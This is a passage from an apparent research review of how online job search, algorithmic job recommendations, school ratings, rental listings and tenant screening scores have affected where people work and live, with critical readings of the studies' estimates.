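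The estimate for job changes is more precise. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.9, so broadband is unlikely to have increased moves between employers by more than about 6%. Bhuller and colleagues suggest that employed people rely more on personal contacts, while unemployed people know less about which jobs are available and gain more from online job advertisements.

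The average distance between home and work grew by only 230 meters, and the study found no evidence that people were more likely to move to a new home. The extra hiring of unemployed people took place within their own commuting area.

### Where the 14% fall in unemployment comes from

Bhuller and colleagues report that broadband may have lowered Norway's steady-state unemployment rate by as much as 14%, which would take a rate of 5% to about 4.3%. The steady-state rate is the level at which as many people lose jobs as find them.

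That fall comes from a model of job search, not from direct observation. The researchers asked which changes in the model would best reproduce their estimates. When only the efficiency of matching could change, unemployment in the model fell by 10.7%. When the cost of keeping a vacancy open could also change, it fell by 7.5%. It fell by 13.8% only when the burden of searching could change too, for both employed and unemployed people.

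That last version fits the estimates slightly better than the others, but it implies that searching became 17% more burdensome for the unemployed and 24% more burdensome for the employed, when online search should have made it less so. This result depends on very imprecise estimates of how much time people spend looking for work. When the researchers adjusted those estimates within their margin of error, searching became less burdensome, and the fall in unemployment hardly changed.

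The choice of estimates for the model to match may matter more. In the data on individuals, full coverage reduced the chance of becoming unemployed again by about 4%. The model is instead set to match a 14% reduction, estimated from data on whole commuting areas. The two estimates are statistically compatible, but the larger one implies a bigger fall in unemployment. American evidence is also less encouraging. Bhuller and colleagues cite a study by Kory Kroft and Devin Pope, who found that the spread of Craigslist across American cities did not change unemployment.

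### Changing the offers or only the search

The clearinghouse and broadband solved different problems. Applicants could find gastroenterology posts because programs advertised them, but they often had to answer one offer before the next program had decided. The clearinghouse let them wait. Norwegian job seekers could find more openings after broadband arrived, but employers still decided when to make an offer and how long to leave it open. This may be why the clearinghouse changed where people worked while online search did not.

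The workers also differed, because every resident has to find a new post when their training ends, while employed Norwegians could stay in their jobs. The clearinghouse therefore only had to change where residents went, whereas many of the Norwegians had homes and families to consider before moving. A better comparison would be a market for new graduates that put its vacancies online without changing how or when employers made offers. If those graduates also became more mobile, the rules about offers would matter less than the gastroenterology case suggests.

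American studies of online job search link it to more job changes. *The Internet and Job Search* (2008) reports that most people who used the internet to look for work already had a job, and that they were more likely than other workers to move to a new employer. According to a 2022 policy brief from Equitable Growth, online search appears to make switching jobs easier and more likely. But people looking for a new job are more likely to change employer however they search. The Norwegian study avoids that problem because broadband reached whole municipalities, including people who were happy in their jobs.

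### The long fall in American mobility

Mobility in the United States began to decline before job sites existed, and any claim about mobility has to account for that. In the Census Bureau's annual survey, about 3% of Americans moved to another state in a typical year of the early 1980s, and about half that share did by the 2010s. The share of workers who changed employer in a given month also fell, from more than 2.5% in the late 1990s to a little over 2% in the 2010s. Part of the decline in job changes is probably measurement error, because a 2007 change in survey procedure left more answers missing.

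A decline on that scale can hide a real effect. If the interstate rate falls by 1.5 points over thirty years, it drops by an average of 0.05 points a year. A job platform that permanently raised the rate by 0.1 points would offset only two years of the decline, and a comparison of the rate before and after its launch could easily show a fall. The same comparison could also make a platform with no effect look as if it reduced moves between states. This is why the check on doctors' earlier moves matters so much in the gastroenterology study.

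Better information could reduce mobility. The economists Greg Kaplan and Sam Schulhofer-Wohl argue that people used to move partly to find out what a place was like, and often moved again when it disappointed them. Someone who can learn about a city online or on a cheap visit may skip both moves. They also argue that pay for a given occupation has become more similar across the country, so people have less reason to move.

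Bhuller and colleagues make a similar argument about jobs. If online search helps people find a suitable job the first time, they have less need to look for another, so falling job mobility in the United States may partly be good news. Their results give this only limited support. Jobs found after unemployment lasted about 5% longer with broadband, but broadband did not reduce moves between employers among people who already had jobs. Such moves become about 6% more common in the version of their model where only matching improves.

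## What happens when many job seekers get algorithmic advice at once?

With broadband, Norwegian job seekers saw more vacancies but still had to choose among them on their own. A recommender system picks out a few vacancies for each person, and the public employment services of Sweden, Denmark and France have tested such advice on hundreds of thousands of people. Advice can help each person who gets it and still do little to raise total employment, because people who follow the same suggestion compete for the same jobs.

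### How the Swedish recommender chooses ten vacancies

The recommender that Le Barbanchon and colleagues built for Platsbanken, the Swedish job board, gives every job seeker and every vacancy 128 numbers. It scores each pair by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the products. To find the numbers, the program holds those for vacancies fixed while it calculates the best ones for each job seeker, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

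Take one such step, with a single number per person and per vacancy. Suppose a nursing vacancy in Uppsala has the number 1, a nursing vacancy in Västerås has 0.9 and a welding vacancy has 0.1. Eva clicked on the Uppsala vacancy but not on the other two. The program looks for the number *x* that brings her scores for the three vacancies, *x*, 0.9*x* and 0.1*x*, as close as possible to 1, 0 and 0. If a click counts 26 times as much as a missing click, the program minimizes

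26(1 − *x*)² + (0.9*x*)² + (0.1*x*)²

The answer is *x* ≈ 0.97. Eva's score is 0.87 for Västerås and 0.10 for welding, so Västerås goes on her list. If a missing click counted as much as a click, *x* would be 0.55 and Västerås would score 0.49, as though she had seen that advertisement and rejected it. The program never uses the text of an advertisement, so the two nursing vacancies have similar numbers only because many of the same people clicked on both.

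Each day, the program recalculated its recommendations from the previous 30 days of clicks for everyone who had opened at least three vacancies. Le Barbanchon and colleagues left out vacancies with more than 200 clicks, roughly the most popular 15%, to avoid sending everyone to the same ones. For each person, the program kept the ten highest-scoring vacancies they had not yet opened. The next day the site showed the first four, with a button for the rest.

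The lists matched job seekers' interests well. Among job seekers who did not see their list, 3% clicked on its top vacancy on the same day, compared with about 0.001% for a vacancy picked at random.

### A small gain in employment

The trial ran from April 2021 to March 2022 and covered 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. Half of the users could see recommendations, and only half of the vacancies could appear in them. Users who saw recommendations clicked on the recommended vacancies 44% more often than other users and applied to them 31% more often. They clicked about 1% less on other vacancies. Their total number of applications did not change detectably, so the recommender mainly changed where people applied.

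The researchers could link about 245,000 of these users to employment records because those users had registered as job seekers. In the March 2023 draft, 60.5% of the untreated users had some work in the months after the trial reached them. The rate among treated users was 0.4 percentage points higher, a rise of 0.7%. Hensvik, one of the three researchers, has posted a newer abstract on her website, in which the rise is 0.6%. The estimated increase in a person's chance of ending up working at a recommended vacancy is also smaller there, at 5% instead of the draft's 10%.

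Even the small gain in employment is uncertain. Randomly splitting 245,000 people into two halves can easily produce a gap of up to 0.4 percentage points by chance, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.8 points.

CORDIS's *Direct Empirical Evidence on Labor Market Search Theories*, the European Commission's summary of the project, credits it with around 500 extra matches in a year, or about 0.4% of the roughly 122,000 registered job seekers who could see recommendations. The estimate therefore seems to be based on the assumption that the other half, who could not see them, lost no matches.

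### Who lost the jobs that others gained?

The two-sided design lets researchers check that assumption, at least for the jobs on people's lists. The program made a list for every user, including those who never saw it, so the researchers could compare hiring across all four combinations of treated and untreated users and vacancies. The percentages in the 2023 draft imply these hiring rates, with the untreated pairs set at 100.

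| | Vacancies the site could recommend | Vacancies the site withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Job seekers who saw recommendations | 105.7 | 97.0 |
| Job seekers who did not | 98.5 | 100 |

The pairs that the site actually recommended gained 5.7, but two other cells lost a total of 4.5. The net gain across the four cells is 1.2, or 0.3% on average. Most of the extra hires at recommended workplaces therefore replaced other hires. The true gain may be larger, because weaker competition from treated users may have raised the last cell. If that cell would have been 99.5 without the recommender, the average gain would be 0.8%.

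Le Barbanchon and colleagues describe congestion as negligible, but they measure only how much extra competition reduced the treated users' own gain. Untreated users did 1.5% worse at vacancies that the site could recommend. If the same loss applied to the treated users' additional hires, it reduced their gain of about 2% on listed jobs by less than 0.1 percentage points.

That 2% is also hard to reconcile with the gain in overall employment. The draft covers 59 million pairs of a registered job seeker and a listed vacancy, and about 0.04% of untreated pairs ended in a hire. At that rate, the half of the pairs belonging to treated users should have produced about 11,800 hires, and a 2% gain adds about 250. Spread over 200,000 treated people, that is about 0.1 points, compared with the 0.4 points found for overall employment. The rest would have to come from jobs that were not on the lists,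 although treated users clicked on those less, or from hires missing from the website's records. A true effect near the bottom of the range seems more likely.

The researchers also compared whole markets. They divided Sweden, excluding Stockholm, into commuting zones and split each zone into a high-skill and a low-skill market. For the last five months of the experiment, they switched recommendations off in a random half of these markets. Vacancies withheld from the recommendations received slightly fewer clicks and applications in markets where the recommender stayed on than in markets where it was off, but the differences were within the margin of error. The test would have missed a small loss, and it tracked vacancies and firm size, not the number of people who found work.

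The simplest reason for the low congestion is that the recommender moved few applications. A vacancy received about 2% more applications when the site could recommend it. Vacancies got about 5.4 applications a week and usually stayed open for about a month, so the increase was less than one extra application for every two vacancies.

### Danish advice worked until most people had it

Altmann and colleagues tested simpler advice on all 92,098 Danes who were receiving unemployment benefits on March 17, 2019. Recipients have to log in to the national job site at least once a week, and its start page had room for two information cards. The first card gave the number of vacancies within 50 km in the occupations listed in the person's search profile. The second suggested up to three other occupations, chosen from the five that unemployed people had most often moved into from one of the listed occupations.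 Some people got one card, some got both, and a control group saw only general information about the site.

The researchers advised no job seekers in 10 of Denmark's 98 municipalities, 60% in 44 others, and 90% in the remaining 44. Because people look for work across municipal borders, they measured exposure as the share of job seekers advised across a person's own municipality and all neighboring ones. The table shows hours worked over the following year, compared with unadvised people in areas where fewer than half got advice. The average was 779 hours.

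| Share advised in the area | Occupation card | Vacancy card | Both cards | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | +76 | +73 | +52 | 0 |
| 50–75% | +9 | +27 | +10 | +7 |
| Over 75% | +3 | +9 | +5 | +15 |

Either card raised hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5% in areas where fewer than half of job seekers got advice. In areas where more than three-quarters got it, advised people did no better than their unadvised neighbors. An analysis that did not account for the share of people advised would have shown a gain of about 2% from the vacancy card after a year and no lasting gain from the others.

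Unadvised people did not lose. They may have gained slightly, although the 15 hours in the last row are within the margin of error. The advised people seem to have crowded one another. Two warehouse workers with the same search profile draw their suggestions from the same five occupations, so if both follow the advice, they compete with each other. The application records support this. When few people had advice, those who did applied in occupations with fewer applicants per vacancy than unadvised people did, and this advantage shrank as more people got advice.

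The large gain in the first row depends on an unusual group, advised people who lived next to one of the ten municipalities that gave no advice. All the other municipalities advised at least 60%, so no other advised person could live in an area below 50%. Some of the unadvised people in the comparison lived in those ten municipalities, so part of the gap could reflect differences between places. Altmann and colleagues checked for this with people who were unemployed a year before the trial. They found no significant link between the later share of advised people and the earlier group's hours or earnings, which makes a large bias less likely.

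The size of the gain is harder to explain. The occupation card raised the share of applications that went to suggested occupations from 26.5% to 27.1%. Danish benefit rules require about two registered applications a week, so over six months the card redirected about one application for every three people. Each redirected application would have to add more than 200 hours of work to produce the average gain of 76 hours per person. The card may also have changed behavior not recorded in this data, such as which employers people approached. But the true gain is probably smaller than 8.5–9.5%, even where few people had advice.

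### Why Sweden and Denmark seem to disagree

The two trials' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. In the Danish areas where over three-quarters of job seekers had advice, advised people worked 3 to 9 hours more than unadvised people in the low-exposure areas. This difference is 0.3% to 1.2% of the average and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The Swedish gain of 0.6% is near the middle of that range. The main difference is that the Danish trial also measured the effect of advice when few people have it, which the Swedish trial could not do because it treated half of the users wherever the recommender was on.

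Le Barbanchon and colleagues attribute the low congestion they found to giving job seekers personalized lists of vacancies rather than broad advice about occupations. This is plausible, since a list based on one person's clicks will differ from most other people's. But the Swedish lists still overlapped. A vacancy with 60 clicks in the previous month had a 50% chance of being on at least one list, and those that were listed appeared on about a hundred lists.

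The Swedish intervention was also weaker. The Danish cards stayed for months in the middle of a page that every benefit recipient had to open each week. The Swedish suggestions sat lower on the page, on a website that many people with jobs also browse, and the 2023 draft found effects on hiring about twice as large for unemployed people as for the average user. If the weaker intervention explains the low congestion in Sweden, a more effective recommender could cause congestion like that in Denmark. So could software that writes applications for people, because they would act on more of the suggestions they see.

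Researchers could separate these explanations by offering both kinds of advice to 25%, 50% and 90% of job seekers in different commuting zones and counting how many people in each zone find work. If lists of vacancies still help at 90% but advice about occupations does not, personalization is the reason.

### Sending applicants where firms are hiring

Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) planned for congestion from the start in a French trial, described in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*. They worked with La Bonne Boîte, a French employment service website that uses administrative records to predict which firms will hire in each occupation, whether or not they have advertised a job. The researchers emailed about 500,000 job seekers links to particular firms, chosen from 40,000 establishments, and left about 300,000 others as a control group.

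The researchers chose the links to maximize the expected number of hires across all job seekers. Suppose the first ten applicants to a fast-growing firm each have a 10% chance of a job and the next ten each have 5%, while the first ten applicants to a slower-growing firm each have 7%. A program that picks the best firm for each person separately sends all twenty to the fast-growing firm, and 1.5 of them get jobs on average. Sending ten to each firm raises the average to 1.7. The researchers' model also assumed that applicants are less likely to be hired outside their own occupation, so it suggested a neighboring occupation only when firms there were hiring much more.

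The emails raised the rate at which people found short-term jobs by 1%. Hiring rose at La Bonne Boîte firms and did not change elsewhere. People were 18% more likely to be hired by a firm if it was recommended to them, but the emails raised the share of people who applied to a given recommended firm by only one percentage point, to about 7%. Each additional application had about a 1 in 143 chance of leading to a job.

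An application to a recommended firm was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one to the average La Bonne Boîte firm. Applications succeeded 3.4 times as often at firms with above-median predicted hiring as at other firms. The researchers also varied how many people they sent to each firm. Success rates seemed to fall as applications rose, but too few people applied for a precise estimate.

General advice had less effect. In *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down*, a trial with 212,277 people, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues encouraged French job seekers to use a website that offered search tips and suggested occupations and places to look. The website slightly changed how people searched but did not raise employment.

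Telling applicants how much competition a job has also shifts where they apply. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search* reports several experiments on an online job platform. When the platform labeled jobs that had few or no applicants, applications to those jobs rose by 0.9% to 6.4%. Unlike a recommender, such a label changes as people respond, because a job loses it once enough of them apply.

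### Jobs people like and jobs they can get

The Swedish program predicts clicks and La Bonne Boîte predicts hires. Neither measures how much a job seeker gains from seeing a vacancy, which *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) tries to do. In its model, the value of showing someone a vacancy is

*p* × *σ* ln(1 + *e*<sup>Δ/*σ*</sup>)

Here *p* is the chance that an application succeeds, and Δ is the job's appeal minus the minimum that makes applying worthwhile. That minimum is higher when *p* is low, because rejected applications waste time and lower morale. *σ* measures how much tastes vary for reasons the program cannot observe. The chance that the person applies depends only on Δ/*σ*.

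Suppose *σ* is 1. One job has Δ = 1 and a 5% chance of success, and another has Δ = 0.5 and a 10% chance. People apply to the first 73% of the time and to the second 62% of the time, so a program that predicts applications ranks the first job higher. The second job is worth more, 0.097 compared with 0.066, but the program misses this because an application shows that a job was worth trying for, not by how much.

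The study ran two experiments with the French employment service. The first compared a ranking based on job seekers' stated preferences, a machine-learning ranking based on predicted hires, and combinations of the two. Job seekers responded better to the combinations. The second experiment added a ranking by predicted applications and an approximation of the model's ideal ranking. Both drew far more clicks and applications than the stated-preference and predicted-hire rankings. The approximation scored highest on the model's own measure of benefit to job seekers, but the ranking by predicted applications scored only modestly lower.

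The researchers designed these experiments to compare rankings, not to measure employment. Their model also covers one job seeker at a time and takes the chance of success as given. If a program shows fifty people a vacancy for one job, they cannot each have a 10% chance of getting it. Behaghel and colleagues' method accounts for this competition but does not estimate how much each person would like the job, so a service would have to combine the two approaches to do both.

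### Advising employers

Recommendations can also go to employers. Horton (2017), in *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations*, studied an online freelance marketplace where a program suggested candidates to some employers with open jobs. Among employers with technical vacancies, those who received suggestions were 20% more likely to fill them. The candidates they recruited were statistically indistinguishable from those employers recruited on their own. Suggestions helped most with vacancies that were likely to attract few applicants.

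Horton found no sign that employers who got suggestions hired fewer freelancers the program had not suggested. But a suggested freelancer might otherwise have taken a job from another employer, so the 20% is a good estimate of new matches only if plenty of suitable freelancers were available. That is more likely in a marketplace where people anywhere can do the work than in a town short of nurses.

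### Do people end up in different occupations or places?

The Swedish lists led people to search in more occupations but, on average, not farther from home. Untreated users clicked on vacancies about 50 km from home, and the jobs they took were 17 km closer. The vacancies on their lists were closer than those they clicked on but farther away than the jobs they took. Only people who had been searching close to home got lists of vacancies farther away than the ones they had clicked on.

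The two versions of the Swedish results differ on which recommendations worked best. In the 2023 draft, the effects on hiring were larger for vacancies farther from home and did not clearly differ by occupation. Hensvik's newer abstract reports larger effects for people who were already searching over a wide area, and suggests that advice worked better when it broadened the range of occupations. In either case, most of the extra hires may be conventional ones, because the effects are percentage increases on very different hiring rates. If 8 in 10,000 recommendations of a nearby vacancy lead to a hire, a 5% rise adds 0.4 hires. If 1 in 10,000 recommendations of a distant vacancy leads to a hire, a 20% rise adds only 0.2.

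Employers limit occupational change too. In the French trial, applications within a job seeker's own occupation succeeded 1.5 times as often as those to neighboring occupations. Danish job seekers who got the occupation card sent slightly more applications outside the occupations in their profile. In a simple comparison, they earned 2.4% more than unadvised job seekers over the first six months, but the difference was no longer statistically significant by the end of the year.

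These effects would be too small to show up in national figures on labor mobility. Even if all 500 extra matches in Sweden had put people in a new occupation or town, they would be about 0.01% of a workforce of more than five million. A national rollout might have several times the effect, since the trial advised only half of the users and withheld half of the vacancies, but that would still be tiny compared with the number of people who change jobs every year.

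The trials are also too short to show whether a change lasts. The Danish study followed people for 12 months and the Swedish one for at most 15. A shop worker who takes a care job after seeing a recommendation may be back in a shop two years later, or may train as a nurse, and the employment records would look the same at first. Denmark's registers record people's jobs year after year, so they could distinguish these cases. Researchers could compare the occupations and municipalities in which the 92,098 people from 2019 were working five years later, between those who got the cards and those who did not. The pandemic disrupted everyone's search a year into the trial, but it should have affected both groups in a municipality about equally.

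## Have online ratings, listings and screening scores changed where people live?

Algorithms now affect how people find a home, judge the neighborhood, satisfy the seller or landlord, and move in. But only two of the main studies, both of online school ratings, have data on where people ended up living. Studies of listings, automated valuations and tenant screening measure an earlier step, such as which homes landlords advertise or which applicants they say they would accept.

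### School ratings arrive state by state

In most of the United States, a child's address determines which public school they attend, so parents choose a home and a school together. GreatSchools, a California nonprofit, rates public schools from 1 to 10, and property sites such as Zillow show the ratings beside their listings. GreatSchools data covered 4,643 zip codes in five states in 2006 and 20,423 in 48 states and Washington, DC, by 2012.

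*Who Captures the Value from Organizational Ratings*, by Sharique Hasan and Anuj Kumar, uses this growth to compare places that had ratings with places that did not yet have them. GreatSchools generally released a whole state's results at once, and Hasan and Kumar found no sign that it favored richer areas. They measured school quality by math pass rates from before the ratings appeared, so the children of people who moved in later could not affect the measure.

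The table compares zip codes within the same metropolitan area. It shows how the gap between a zip code with average schools and one with schools a standard deviation better changed after ratings appeared.

| Outcome | Change in the gap | Average zip code |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | +5.3% | $226,162 |
| Households with income over $100,000 | +54 | 1,268 |
| White residents | +71 | 9,869 |
| Asian residents | +14 | 849 |
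| Hispanic residents | −52 | 2,941 |
| Black residents | +13 (not significant) | 1,986 |
| Residents with an associate's degree or higher | +17 | 3,993 |
| People who moved in during the past year | +56 | 2,259 |

Hasan and Kumar put the price effect at $3,812, on top of an existing gap of $70,608. That figure seems too low because their regression measures a change in the ratio of prices, not in the dollar gap. If a home costs $226,000 in the average area and $297,000 in the better one, a 5.3% rise in the ratio adds about $16,000 to the gap.

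The population changes are much smaller, at 0.7% of White residents and 1.8% of Hispanic residents. Prices can adjust as soon as buyers change their minds, but the population changes only as people move.

### Did the ratings cause the gap to widen?

The regression allows average prices in each metropolitan area to change every year, but it assumes that the price gap between areas with better and worse schools would have stayed the same without ratings. The price data cover fifteen years, so the years after a state got ratings are on average 7.5 years later than the years before. If rising income inequality had been widening the gap everywhere by 0.7% a year, the method would produce almost the same 5.3% even if ratings had no effect.

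Hasan and Kumar found that house prices in areas with better and worse schools had followed parallel trends before the ratings appeared, so an earlier trend is unlikely to explain the later difference. But half of the zip codes got ratings in 2012, as the housing market was recovering from the crash, and the recovery may have favored places with good schools.

They also used a method better suited to staggered rollouts, comparing zip codes in the upper and lower halves of school quality. The price gap between the halves widened by 2.7%. The halves probably differ by more than one standard deviation, so this effect is at most about half the size of the main one.

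The income result has a different weakness, because the tax data count households that reported more than $100,000, a threshold that does not rise with inflation. Before the ratings, the better area had 633 more such households than the average one. If the number of these households had grown by 8.5% in both areas without anyone moving, the gap would have widened by 54 households, which is the whole estimated effect.

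The data on race, education and migration begin in 2010 or 2011, when several states already had ratings, so those states have no figures from before the ratings. The Census Bureau publishes zip-code survey results only as five-year averages. For a state that got ratings in 2012, the 2013 figure covers 2009 to 2013, mostly years before the ratings could have had an effect.

*Digitization and Divergence* (Hasan and Kumar, 2018), an earlier version of the study, measured school quality by the previous year's results, which newcomers' children could already have raised. It estimated that the price gap between areas two standard deviations apart grew by $2,249 for each year of ratings. The published version is more cautious and acknowledges that some bias may remain.

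Other evidence makes an effect on prices plausible. Hasan and Kumar cite David Figlio and Maurice Lucas's finding that house prices responded when Florida began giving its schools letter grades. Hasan and Kumar also found that areas diverged more where high-speed internet was common. They interpret this as evidence that families differed in their ability to act on ratings, not in their access to them, but we would also expect this pattern if online ratings caused the divergence. Ratings probably widened the price gap, though perhaps by less than 5%. Their effect on who lives where is much less certain.

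### How a test score reflects who attends a school

Until a few years ago, GreatSchools ranked each school within its state by the share of students who passed each test, then averaged the ranks. Pass rates depend heavily on family background, so ratings based on them reflect income and race even when neither is used in the calculation.

Suppose two schools teach equally well. At both, 80% of children from well-off families and 50% of children from poor families pass. Well-off children make up 80% of the students at the first school and 20% at the second, so the pass rates are 74% and 56%, and the first school gets the higher rating. If the ratings then attract well-off families to the first school until the shares are 90% and 10%, the pass rates become 77% and 53%. The gap has grown from 18 points to 24, although the teaching has not changed. The next ratings will make the first school look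 even better.

GreatSchools has since added other measures, including students' year-to-year improvement. A rating based on improvement would avoid much of this problem, but parents may not follow it. Bergman, Chan and Kapor (2020), in *Housing Search Frictions*, cite research on centralized school choice in which families either could not tell how much a school added to learning or did not respond to it.

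### Showing school ratings to low-income families

Bergman and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on GoSection8, the largest American listings site for families with housing vouchers. These federal subsidies help low-income families rent from private landlords. A family usually pays 30% of its income toward rent, and the government covers the rest up to a maximum. At the time, neither of the two largest listings sites for voucher holders showed school ratings.

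The researchers recruited 5,743 users from May 2015 to February 2017. Each listing that the treatment group opened included a map with the GreatSchools ratings of the schools assigned to that address, while the control group saw the same listings without the ratings. The researchers then used federal housing records to find the later addresses of 1,969 voucher holders, about two-thirds of those who had reported having a voucher.

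Both groups looked at about the same number of listings, which makes sense because the ratings appeared only after someone opened one. The treatment group sent more inquiries to landlords, mostly about homes with schools rated between 3 and 5. They also ended up living in different places:

- Their assigned schools had ratings 0.26 points higher, equivalent to a pass rate 1.5 percentage points higher.
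- Those schools had 3 percentage points fewer Black or Hispanic students and 2 points fewer students receiving free or reduced-price lunches.
- Their trip downtown was about 2 minutes longer, compared with an average of 15 minutes in the control group.
- Their neighborhoods were less walkable, but they paid about the same rent.

The neighborhoods themselves changed little. The poverty rate was about one percentage point lower, compared with 15 points lower in Moving to Opportunity, an earlier federal experiment with vouchers.

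Bergman and colleagues used a search model to study why ratings made a difference. They estimated that families expected schools to be worse than they were, given the other characteristics of the neighborhood, and therefore overlooked good schools within reach. They also estimated that families who saw ratings would have accepted a trip downtown 54 minutes longer for a school 10 percentile points better. Ignoring families' lack of information would have lowered this estimate to 24 minutes, which would suggest that these families cared less than half as much about schools. The 54-minute figure is a long extrapolation from moves that added about 2 minutes, but the comparison between the two figures is more credible because the ratings were assigned at random.

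### Why ratings helped poorer families in one study and widened gaps in the other

Both results can be true because Hasan and Kumar measured differences between areas, while Bergman and colleagues measured where particular families went. About a thousand voucher holders could move near slightly better schools without visibly changing the zip codes they left or joined.

The main reason for the difference is probably price. Suppose two schools each have 100 homes nearby, with 50 richer and 50 poorer families living in them. Ratings then reveal that one school is better. The richer families would pay up to $200 a month more to live near it, and the poorer families up to $80 more. The richer families therefore outbid the poorer ones for all 100 homes near the better school, and the two groups separate completely. The poorer families saw the same ratings and wanted the same school, but they could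 not afford to live near it.

A family with a voucher pays about the same wherever it rents, as long as the rent is below the maximum. Ratings can therefore help it choose a better school without raising its costs. But if rents near that school rise above the maximum, voucher holders are priced out too.

*Zoned Out* (2025), a theoretical study of school choice, argues that when schools give priority to nearby residents, families in effect bid for places through the housing market. In one benchmark, where schools ignore address when allocating places, segregation disappears. But a lottery for a popular school also admits some children whose families care little about it, so the match between students and schools may get worse.

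The two studies also differ in scale, since GreatSchools made school ratings available across whole states while the voucher experiment averaged about three participants per market. Those participants hardly competed with one another, so the experiment measured the advantage of having information that most other voucher holders lacked. According to J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, the voucher housing site has since given school information to all its users. In the Danish job-search trial, advice stopped helping once most people had it. School information could likewise stop helping voucher holders, because few of the homes on the site are near highly rated schools.

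### Which neighborhoods appear online

A rating is useful only if there is a home to rent nearby, and landlords do not advertise homes equally across neighborhoods. Boeing and colleagues review an analysis of 1.4 million Craigslist rental listings from 2014, which compared each neighborhood's share of listings with its share of vacant rentals. More than half of majority-White neighborhoods had more listings than their vacancies would predict, compared with less than a quarter of majority-Black or Latino neighborhoods. Neighborhoods with more listings than predicted had average incomes $21,000 higher than those with fewer.

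In 1.7 million advertisements from 2017 and 2018, landlords in poorer, Black and Latino neighborhoods also wrote less about the home and more about which tenants they would reject. Poverty alone did not explain the difference, because advertisements in Black neighborhoods that were not poor were about 32 words shorter than those in similar White neighborhoods. This gap was much larger in Salt Lake City and almost absent in Pittsburgh and Tampa. Advertisements in Asian neighborhoods were longer than those in White ones.

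Vacancies are an imperfect measure because a home that rents in a week may never appear as vacant in a survey. *Segmented Information, Segregated Outcomes* (Hess, Walter and colleagues, 2022) instead used the number of renters who had moved in during the past year. It compared about 77,000 advertisements on GoSection8 with about 2.4 million on Craigslist, Zillow and Apartments.com, all from late 2020 to mid-2021.

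Neighborhoods missing from the mainstream sites were often listed on GoSection8. In Chicago, Craigslist had too few advertisements for the South and West Sides, where more Black and Latino people live, and GoSection8 had too few for the whiter North Side. The split between the sites was greater in metropolitan areas with a higher dissimilarity index, the standard measure of how unevenly two groups are spread across neighborhoods.

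GoSection8's listings were about 30 percentage points more likely to have rents below the government's fair-rent benchmark, but only 3 to 4 points more likely within the same neighborhood. Its rents were lower mostly because its homes were in cheaper neighborhoods, which were poorer and already had more voucher holders.

The order of the results may add to the effect. GoSection8 placed all paid advertisements above free ones, and the paid ones had about 30% higher odds of being in a neighborhood with a poverty rate of at least 20%. Hess and colleagues suggest that landlords who struggle to find tenants in such places have the most to gain from voucher holders, whose rent comes partly from the government. A family that looks only at the first page would then see a larger share of homes in high-poverty neighborhoods than the site has overall.

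Neither study followed the people who searched. GoSection8 may have few advertisements in richer areas because landlords there refuse vouchers, in which case the site reflects segregation without adding to it. In the voucher experiment, changing the information on listings changed where some families lived, so gaps in listings could matter too, but the experiment did not measure how much.

### Automated valuations in richer and poorer areas

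Zillow also publishes the Zestimate, an automated estimate of what each home is worth. In *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, Runshan Fu and colleagues examined its effects on sales and found that both richer and poorer neighborhoods benefited. Poorer neighborhoods gained more because people there had been less certain what homes were worth. They gained more even though the estimates were less accurate there, which had raised the concern that richer sellers and buyers would get most of the benefit.

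A less accurate automated estimate can be more useful to homeowners if their own estimates are also less accurate. Suppose owners in a poorer area typically misjudge their home's value by $20,000 and the automated estimate is typically wrong by $10,000, while in a richer area the errors are $10,000 and $7,000. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, combining both estimates in the best way cuts the owners' typical error from $20,000 to about $9,000 in the poorer area and from $10,000 to about $6,000 in the richer one. The reduction is more than twice as large in the poorer area.

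Sellers who know what a home is worth can wait for a buyer who values it highly instead of accepting an early low offer. Fu and colleagues used a market model to calculate how much sellers and buyers gained from this. These gains from sales don't show whether different people moved into the neighborhoods. Higher sale prices in a poorer area could help its owners and hurt its renters.

### How landlords use a risk score

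Applicants for rented homes also need the approval of the landlord, who may buy a screening report with credit, eviction and criminal records. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) reports that almost two-thirds of 400 landlords surveyed in California had received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation.

*Which Information Matters* (So, 2022) tested how the design of a tenant screening report affects landlords' decisions. The study recruited 209 self-described landlords through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each judged 25 invented applicants, choosing to accept, accept with a deposit or reject each one. Some landlords saw only that a record existed, others saw its details, and a third group saw a risk score with the details behind a link.

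The medium-risk records included arrests, misdemeanors, and eviction cases that a judge had dismissed or the parties had settled. High-risk records included eviction orders and felony convictions. So's estimates imply these acceptance rates:

| Applicant's record | Existence of record only | Details, no score | Score, details behind a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Medium risk | 74% | 72% | 62% |
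| High risk | 73% | 60% | 39% |

Details made landlords stricter with people who had serious records, but did not make them more lenient with the rest. Scores reduced acceptance in both groups. Among applicants whom landlords accepted on condition of a deposit, scores also raised the deposit for those with records by about a third of a month's rent or more, relative to the change for those without records.

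So describes this as automation bias, a tendency to follow a computer's assessment even when better information is available. But the third format added a score and also moved the details behind a link, and some landlords may have relied on the score because they did not click. A version with the score and the details on the same page would separate these explanations.

Almost half of the landlords who explained their approach to eviction records said they rejected anyone who had one, and most did not distinguish between a filing and an actual eviction. Yet in Washington, DC, only 5.5% of the eviction cases landlords filed in 2018 ended with the tenant's removal. Landlords often file to collect late rent, and the record can remain after the tenant has paid.

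The decisions were hypothetical, and 87% of the participants managed ten or fewer homes. Larger landlords rely more on software, so scores may have a greater effect on their decisions. These landlords may also set a cutoff score in advance and never read the screening report.

### Exceptions written into the rules

*Exceptions in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), by Barbara Kiviat, Sara Sternberg Greene and Hesu Yoon, examines how landlords treat applicants with bad records. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the three researchers interviewed 88 people involved in leasing decisions in Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California. Landlords who judged each case individually made exceptions, but so did companies that applied automated rules, because rejecting every applicant with a bad record would have left homes empty.

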